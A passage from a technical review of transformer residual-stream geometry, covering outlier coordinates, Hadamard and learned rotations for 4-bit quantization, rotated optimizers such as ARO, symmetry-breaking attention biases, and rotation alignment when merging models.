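The paper includes a control that ranks directions by variance alone. With both methods, prompts clustered more tightly in the high-variance groups than in the remainder. The control recovered 80 per cent of this difference for the reworded questions, 71 per cent for the story openings and 46 per cent for the most varied prompts. But the control also divides the directions into groups differently, and the paper acknowledges that it does not isolate the effect of the prediction. Guda suggests repeating the analysis with the unembedding vectors of other tokens. If those gave the same pattern, the predicted token would have no special role in it.

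The predicted token's vector is privileged by use in one uncontroversial sense, because the model computes the token's score as the dot product of that vector and the residual stream. A coordinate axis has a different kind of privilege, which doesn't depend on the prediction and disappears after a rotation. A direction can be essential even if it doesn't lie on an axis, and unusual statistics along an axis don't necessarily mean that the axis carries information.

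Directions far from the prediction can also be important. Shuffling the remainder at an early layer changed the next-token probabilities 50 to 1,000 times as much as scrambling either of the two smaller groups. But the remainder is much larger than those groups and probably contains most of the nearly constant values on outlier coordinates.

### Whether outlier coordinates carry meaning

*BERT Busters* and Dettmers and colleagues both found that disabling a handful of outlier coordinates badly damages a model. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* overlooks these ablation results when it states that researchers have so far described the privileged coordinate axes only as anomalies, without a functional role.

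Such damage shows that the model depends on the coordinate's large value, but not that the value carries information. Suppose a stream of width 4,096 has one coordinate at 1,000 and the rest have a standard deviation of 1. Its root-mean-square size is about 15.7. Setting the large coordinate to 0 lowers this to about 1, so RMSNorm makes every other coordinate nearly 16 times as large as before. The next layer then receives inputs far outside its usual range, even if the outlier was identical for every token and so carried no information about any of them.

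Replacing the coordinate with its average value would be a better test. If the model still worked, it would need the outlier only as a constant, but if performance fell, the variation between tokens would matter.

The optimizer experiments support only the claim that the location of outlier coordinates is an artifact. Models trained without Adam's dependence on the axes can reach the same loss with almost no outliers, so no information has to lie along a coordinate axis. Those models could still carry the same information along a direction that spreads over many coordinates. Some of the largest values also seem to have a function in the computation, since they accompany attention sinks, but they need not represent anything in the text.

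Sparse autoencoders could provide more direct evidence, because their features can point in any direction. An outlier coordinate would have a recognizable meaning if a feature lay mostly along it and was active on a particular kind of text. The autoencoder comparisons in Pythia-70m do not settle this, because they subtract each coordinate's mean, which removes nearly constant outliers.

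## Rotations in quantization, training and model merging

Since many rotations leave a model's output unchanged, engineers can choose whichever is most useful. Rotating a finished model spreads its outlier values across more coordinates, so it loses less accuracy when its numbers are rounded to 4 bits. Rotating the axes an optimizer works along can speed up training. Rotations also complicate model merging, because two models that compute the same function in different coordinate systems average badly until one is rotated to match the other.

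### Why one large coordinate wastes precision

Quantization stores numbers in few bits to save memory and time. A simple 4-bit scheme stores each coordinate of a vector as a whole number from −7 to 7, plus one step size for the whole vector. The step size is the largest absolute value divided by 7, so a single large coordinate makes the steps coarse for all the others.

The example below rounds the same vector in two frames. The rotation is a Hadamard matrix, whose entries all have the same magnitude. Here its rows are (1, 1, 1, 1), (1, −1, 1, −1), (1, 1, −1, −1) and (1, −1, −1, 1), each divided by 2.

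| | Original axes | Rotated axes |
|---|---|---|
| Vector | (21, 1, −1, 1) | (11, 9, 11, 11) |
| Step size | 3 | 1.57 |
| Stored integers | (7, 0, 0, 0) | (7, 6, 7, 7) |
| Recovered vector, on the original axes | (21, 0, 0, 0) | (21.21, 0.79, −0.79, 0.79) |
| Sum of squared errors | 3 | 0.18 |

On the original axes, rounding erases everything except the outlier. On the rotated axes, all four coordinates survive approximately.

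The benefit is larger in wide models. Suppose one of 4,096 coordinates is 60 and the others are standard Gaussian. The step size is 8.6, so nearly all the other coordinates round to zero. A Hadamard rotation spreads the 60 across all the coordinates, adding ±60/√4,096 ≈ ±0.94 to each, and the largest magnitude is then about 4.5. The step size falls to about 0.65 and the typical rounding error to about 0.2.

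Rotation does not shorten the vector, so its benefit is limited. If the outlier were 10,000, it would add about 156 to every coordinate, and the step size would still be about 23. Ordinary values near 1 would be lost to rounding with or without the rotation. A fixed Hadamard matrix can also create an outlier; for example, it turns (1, 1, 1, 1) into (2, 0, 0, 0). Flipping the signs of randomly chosen coordinates first makes this very unlikely in a wide model.

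### QuaRot, SpinQuant and the cost of rotating

*QuaRot* uses Hadamard matrices with random signs to quantize weights, activations and the stored keys and values of earlier tokens. The invariance theorem allows the weights to absorb the rotation of the residual stream, so that rotation costs nothing when the model runs. Others need extra computation:

| What the method rotates | Can the weights absorb it? |
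|---|---|
| Residual stream | Yes |
| Values within a head | Yes |
| Queries and keys after rotary encoding | No |
| Hidden neurons of the MLP, after the nonlinearity | Only the inverse rotation |

*QuaRot* also mixes values across heads while the model runs. These extra steps take little computation because they use Hadamard matrices. Multiplying a vector of width 4,096 by an arbitrary rotation takes about 16.8 million multiplications, but a fast algorithm can multiply it by a Hadamard matrix with 49,152 additions and subtractions. With 4-bit weights, activations and stored keys and values, *QuaRot* reported that the perplexity of Llama-2-70B rose by at most 0.47 and that the model kept 99 per cent of its accuracy on tasks tested without examples in the prompt.

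Rotating the stream doesn't change the model's output at full precision, but it does change the rounding error when the model is quantized. *SpinQuant* (2024), from Meta, found that reasoning accuracy differed by up to 13 percentage points between random rotations. It learns the rotations that can be merged into the weights, by minimizing the quantized model's loss on a small sample of text while keeping the matrices orthogonal. For the rotations that must be applied during inference, it uses Hadamard matrices, because they have a fast multiplication algorithm that learned rotations would lack. On Llama-2-7B with 4 bits throughout, it came within 2.9 points of the original model's accuracy.

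Later methods are designed to learn a good rotation with fewer computing resources. *KurTail* (2025) chooses rotations that lower the kurtosis of the activations, one layer at a time, instead of training through the whole model. *KurTail* reports better accuracy than *SpinQuant* and that learning the rotations for Llama-3-70B takes one GPU instead of at least four.

*S2D* shrinks the outliers instead of spreading them. For three vision encoders, CLIP, SigLIP and SigLIP2, it measures how much of the largest activation in an MLP layer comes from the leading singular direction of the weights. In layer 5, this share was 5 per cent for CLIP, 3 per cent for SigLIP and 93 per cent for SigLIP2. In layer 1, it was no more than 8 per cent in any of them, so a dominant singular direction does not explain every layer's largest activation. The three models also differ in more than the length of their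 training.

During fine-tuning, the method adds a penalty proportional to the sum of σⁿ⁺¹ over the singular values σ, with n above 1. Ordinary weight decay corresponds to n = 1 and pulls a singular value of 10 down ten times as hard as a singular value of 1, while n = 2 pulls it down 100 times as hard. To save time, the method applies the penalty only to the leading directions of layers where they dominate. The reported accuracy gains on the ImageNet image dataset are up to 7 per cent with 4-bit weights and activations. Fine-tuning the same kind of model with Muon reduced outliers much less, which suggests that changing the optimizer late does little to remove outliers from earlier training.

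Rotation and this penalty could complement each other. Rotating the residual stream adds no computation at inference, but rotating the MLP's hidden layer does. The penalty reduced large activations in that layer without this added computation. However, it requires further training and changes the function the model computes.

### Choosing the optimizer's axes

*ARO*, from Microsoft Research and two universities, applies rotation to the optimizer. SOAP and Muon can both be described as working along the singular directions of the gradient. ARO, short for Adaptively Rotated Optimization, instead chooses axes that suit the update rule. If M is the running average of a weight matrix's gradient, f is the rule and η is the learning rate, each step is

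W ← W − ηR f(RᵀM)

The rotation has an effect only if the rule f depends on the axes, because R and Rᵀ cancel when f is equivariant, as gradient descent and Muon are.

A better choice of axes can make the sign update lower the loss faster. For a gradient of (0.94, 0.34), at 20 degrees to the first axis, the sign step lowers the loss at a rate of 0.94 + 0.34 = 1.28. If R first rotates the gradient to 45 degrees, the sign step points exactly along the rotated gradient. Rotating back gives a step of the same length, 1.41, along the original gradient, and the loss falls at a rate of 1.41. One rotation cannot align every column of a matrix this way, so R has to be a compromise.

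Finding the R that lowers the loss fastest is hard because R appears twice in the update. ARO keeps the inner copy at its previous value, R_old, and solves for the outer one. This leads to the rule

R = QR(M f(R_oldᵀM)ᵀ)

where QR(·) returns the orthogonal factor of a matrix's QR decomposition, which splits it into an orthogonal and a triangular matrix. The exact solution would use a different orthogonal factor, but *ARO* reports that this one handles noisy gradients better. Choosing R more aggressively does not seem to help. In one test, ten extra optimization steps for each rotation increased the predicted rate of loss reduction but hardly improved the final loss.

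The default rule f repeatedly rescales the rows and columns of the gradient to equal length. The table gives the speedup, which is the number of steps the other optimizer needed to reach the same loss divided by the number this optimizer needed. The second column compares the amount of training text with the amount usually considered compute-optimal for the model's size.

| Model | Training text | Speedup over AdamW | Speedup over Muon |
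|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, 1.5 billion parameters | 1× | about 1.3 | about 1.1 |
| Sigma-MoE, 2 billion (200 million active) | 8× | 1.36 | about 1.1 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 4× | 1.32 | 1.13 |

ARO's developers ran these benchmarks themselves, but they gave all optimizers the same learning-rate schedule and update size, and they tuned AdamW's learning rate over full runs for the two smaller models. Tuning at 8 billion parameters would have taken too much compute, so they used the settings of Llama 3.1 8B. A tuned AdamW might narrow the gap at that size. ARO also processed 3 per cent fewer tokens per second in the largest run, which reduces its speedup over AdamW in training time to a factor of about 1.28.

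Experiments with a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 compared ARO's axes with the gradient's singular directions. Rotating to either set of axes improved every rule tested and mattered more than the choice of rule. ARO's additional advantage was smaller, lowering the loss by about 0.02 for the sign rule, 0.008 for the default rule and 0.003 for Adam when the QR decomposition was accurate. The gap was larger with a faster decomposition, but much of it came from numerical stability rather than better axes.

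ARO can also train the embedding and unembedding matrices, which users of Muon usually leave to AdamW. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, Muon diverged when it trained every matrix, while ARO achieved a 1.27-fold speedup over AdamW. In the Sigma-MoE run, using ARO for every matrix became better than leaving the embedding and unembedding matrices to AdamW after training on three to four times the compute-optimal amount of text. Training the embeddings with ARO could matter for outlier coordinates, since training them with Adam can preserve these outliers. But ARO's effect on outliers is an open question, because the benchmarks measure only loss and speed, and ARO rotates only one side of each matrix.

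*ARO* proposes that rotated optimizers work because they exploit the symmetry of the loss. On this view, an ARO step rotates a weight matrix to an equivalent point where the update rule makes faster progress, takes the step there and rotates back. This description is exact only if rotating that matrix alone leaves the loss unchanged. In a transformer, the matrices around the residual stream must rotate together to preserve the loss, so rotating each one separately does not meet this condition. The update is still valid because it does not require moving the weights to the rotated point. *ARO* reports that sharing rotations between layers improves performance, which fits the symmetry explanation better than separate rotations do.

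### Giving attention heads a preferred direction

Silverstein and colleagues remove a symmetry instead of using it. They mainly study Energy Conserving Descent (ECD), an optimizer that treats the weights as a particle moving without friction. The particle becomes heavier as the loss falls, which slows it down. ECD stores less information per weight than Adam but had performed poorly on transformers.

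Their explanation comes from physics, where a system with rotational symmetry has constant angular momentum. Attention heads have such a symmetry, so part of ECD's fixed energy can go into motion that doesn't affect the model's output. The researchers break this symmetry by adding untrained random biases to the queries (b_Q) and values (b_V).

The biases have a mean of 0.5 per coordinate for b_Q and either 0 or 0.5 for b_V. They change with every batch because one fixed bias would still allow all the rotations that leave its direction unchanged. After training, the model uses only the means, so some of the symmetry returns.

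The researchers trained 124-million-parameter GPT-2 models on 500 million tokens of educational web text. The table shows the best validation loss from two random seeds, with a mean of 0 for b_V.

| Optimizer | Standard attention | With random biases | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECD | 3.93 | 3.35 | −0.58 |
| SGD with momentum | 3.84 | 3.67 | −0.17 |
| SOAP | 3.49 | 3.33 | −0.16 |
| AdamW | 3.38 | 3.53 | +0.15 |

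The three optimizers that gained respect the rotational symmetry at least approximately, and AdamW, which already breaks it, did worse. The theory predicts this pattern, but four optimizers with two seeds each are a small sample. The SGD run also started with some initial velocity so that it could have angular momentum, yet a run that started at rest, with no angular momentum to conserve, reached almost the same loss without the biases (3.85). Angular momentum therefore does not seem to have held SGD back, and the biases may help it in some other way.

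The benefit also depends heavily on the MLP's activation function. The models in the table use PReLU, which has a trainable slope. With the more common GELU, ECD reached a loss of 3.17 without biases, and adding them lowered it by only 0.03. Switching the activation function thus helped ECD more than breaking the symmetry did.

The query bias also makes the heads easier to interpret. It adds b_Q·k to the score of every token with key k, before the division by √d_h, so a head can favour a type of token by aligning those tokens' keys with b_Q. In a head of width 64, the mean bias has length 4. A bias of that length would multiply the unnormalized attention weight of a key of length 8 by about 19 if the cosine between them were 0.73. In the models trained with ECD, 0.73 was the average cosine for the tokens most aligned with the bias, compared with 0.49 without the biases. One head in the first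 layer favoured words that often begin sentences, such as "Considering" and "Given", and suppressed word fragments. Accuracy on a set of logic puzzles rose by an average of 4.8 points over 12 models, but the standard deviation was 8.8 points, and the researchers do not consider the rise significant.

ARO and the random biases respond to the same symmetry in opposite ways:

| | ARO | Random biases |
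|---|---|---|
| What changes | The optimizer's axes | The model |
| Rotational symmetry of the heads | Remains | Broken during training |
| Who can benefit | Rules that depend on the axes | Mainly optimizers that do not |
| Largest model tested | 8 billion parameters | 124 million parameters |

The evidence for ARO is much stronger, because its advantage holds across three architectures and at realistic scale. So far, the biases have made a large difference only when an optimizer rarely used for transformers was combined with an unusual activation function.

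### Why equivalent models can average badly

Merging combines two trained models by averaging their weights, which can fail even if the models compute the same function. Suppose a head's query and key are both (1, 0), which gives a score of 1. A second model has the same head rotated by 90 degrees, so its query and key are both (0, 1) and its score is also 1. The averaged query and key are both (0.5, 0.5), which gives a score of only 0.5.

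More generally, if the second model's query and key matrices are RW_Q and RW_K, the product that determines the averaged model's scores is

¼ W_Qᵀ(2I + R + Rᵀ)W_K

If R is the identity, this equals the original product W_QᵀW_K. If R is a random rotation in many dimensions, the terms with R and Rᵀ contribute mostly noise, and the scores shrink to about half their size.

The remedy is to rotate one model back before averaging. Finding the best rotation is called the orthogonal Procrustes problem, and it has an exact solution. For a head, place the query and key matrices side by side to form A₁ in the first model and A₂ in the second, since both must rotate together. The aim is to minimize the squared distance

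‖A₁ − RA₂‖²

Rotation does not change the length of A₂, so this is the same as maximizing the sum of the products of corresponding entries of A₁ and RA₂. If A₁A₂ᵀ = UΣVᵀ is a singular value decomposition, that sum equals the trace of (UᵀRV)Σ. The matrix UᵀRV is orthogonal, so none of its entries exceeds 1. The trace is largest when UᵀRV is the identity, so the best rotation is R = UVᵀ. ARO simplifies its choice of axes to the same kind of problem.

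### What alignment cannot repair

Singh tested this method on rotated twins like those in the earlier experiment, but these twins learned to predict text one character at a time. The increase in loss from merging is the merged model's loss on new data minus the twins' average loss. It is measured in nats, the unit for loss computed with natural logarithms.

Merging the twins trained with SGD raised the loss by 0.68 nats without alignment, but did not raise it after alignment. With Adam, merging still raised the loss by 0.052 nats after alignment, which increases perplexity per character by about 5 per cent. Adam twins that differed only by a tiny perturbation merged with no increase in loss, so Adam's sensitivity to small differences does not explain the result. A rotation can align two heads fully only if their products W_QᵀW_K match, and training with Adam had made these products differ.

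Merging unrelated models, which have different random starting weights, gives a penalty of 1.72 nats after the same alignment, about 33 times the penalty for the twins. On modular addition, the penalty is only 0.005 nats for the twins, compared with 4.42 for unrelated models. The alignment covers only rotations inside attention heads, so matching reordered heads or MLP neurons as well might reduce these penalties further.

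Starting both models from the same trained model can remove the penalty. Singh trained one model, made a rotated copy, and trained both for another 1,500 steps with Adam's running averages reset.

| Shared steps | Cost of merging on text, in nats |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.035 to 0.048 |
| 25 and 50 | 0.026 to 0.059 |
| 100 | 0.002 to 0.003 |
| 300 | −0.004 |

The first row and the 0.052 figure come from separate runs. On modular addition, 25 shared steps were enough to remove the penalty, but on text, 50 made no clear difference, so the number of shared steps needed depends on the task.

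Twins that merge with no increase in loss can still have learned different things. After 300 shared steps, their products W_QᵀW_K still differed by 28 per cent, compared with 54 per cent with no shared start. Alignment was also still necessary, since merging those twins without it raised the loss by 0.6 to 0.7 nats. Rotated and unrotated copies of the public GPT-2 small model, after 500 steps of fine-tuning on Shakespeare, also merged with no increase in loss when aligned, but merging them without alignment raised the loss by 0.85 to 1.19 nats.

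LoRA adapters can be merged without alignment. An adapter adds a product BA to a frozen weight matrix, and multiplying B by a rotation and A by the rotation's inverse leaves that product unchanged, so one can average the products instead of the separate factors. In Singh's text experiment, two adapters whose products differed by 28 per cent merged this way with a penalty below 0.00001 nats.

Two papers from 2025 apply rotations to model merging. Earlier methods mainly reordered neurons to line up those with similar functions. *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers* adds a rotation for each attention head's queries and keys and another for its values and outputs, and calculates the best match directly. It reports better merged models on language and vision tasks. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* combines reorderings, rotations and more general invertible maps.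 It reports that the weights of separately trained GPT-2 models can then be averaged in any proportion with little or no increase in loss, as can those of separately trained vision transformers. Much of the increase in loss from merging separately trained models may therefore come from mismatched coordinate frames and orderings that rotating the attention heads alone cannot correct.
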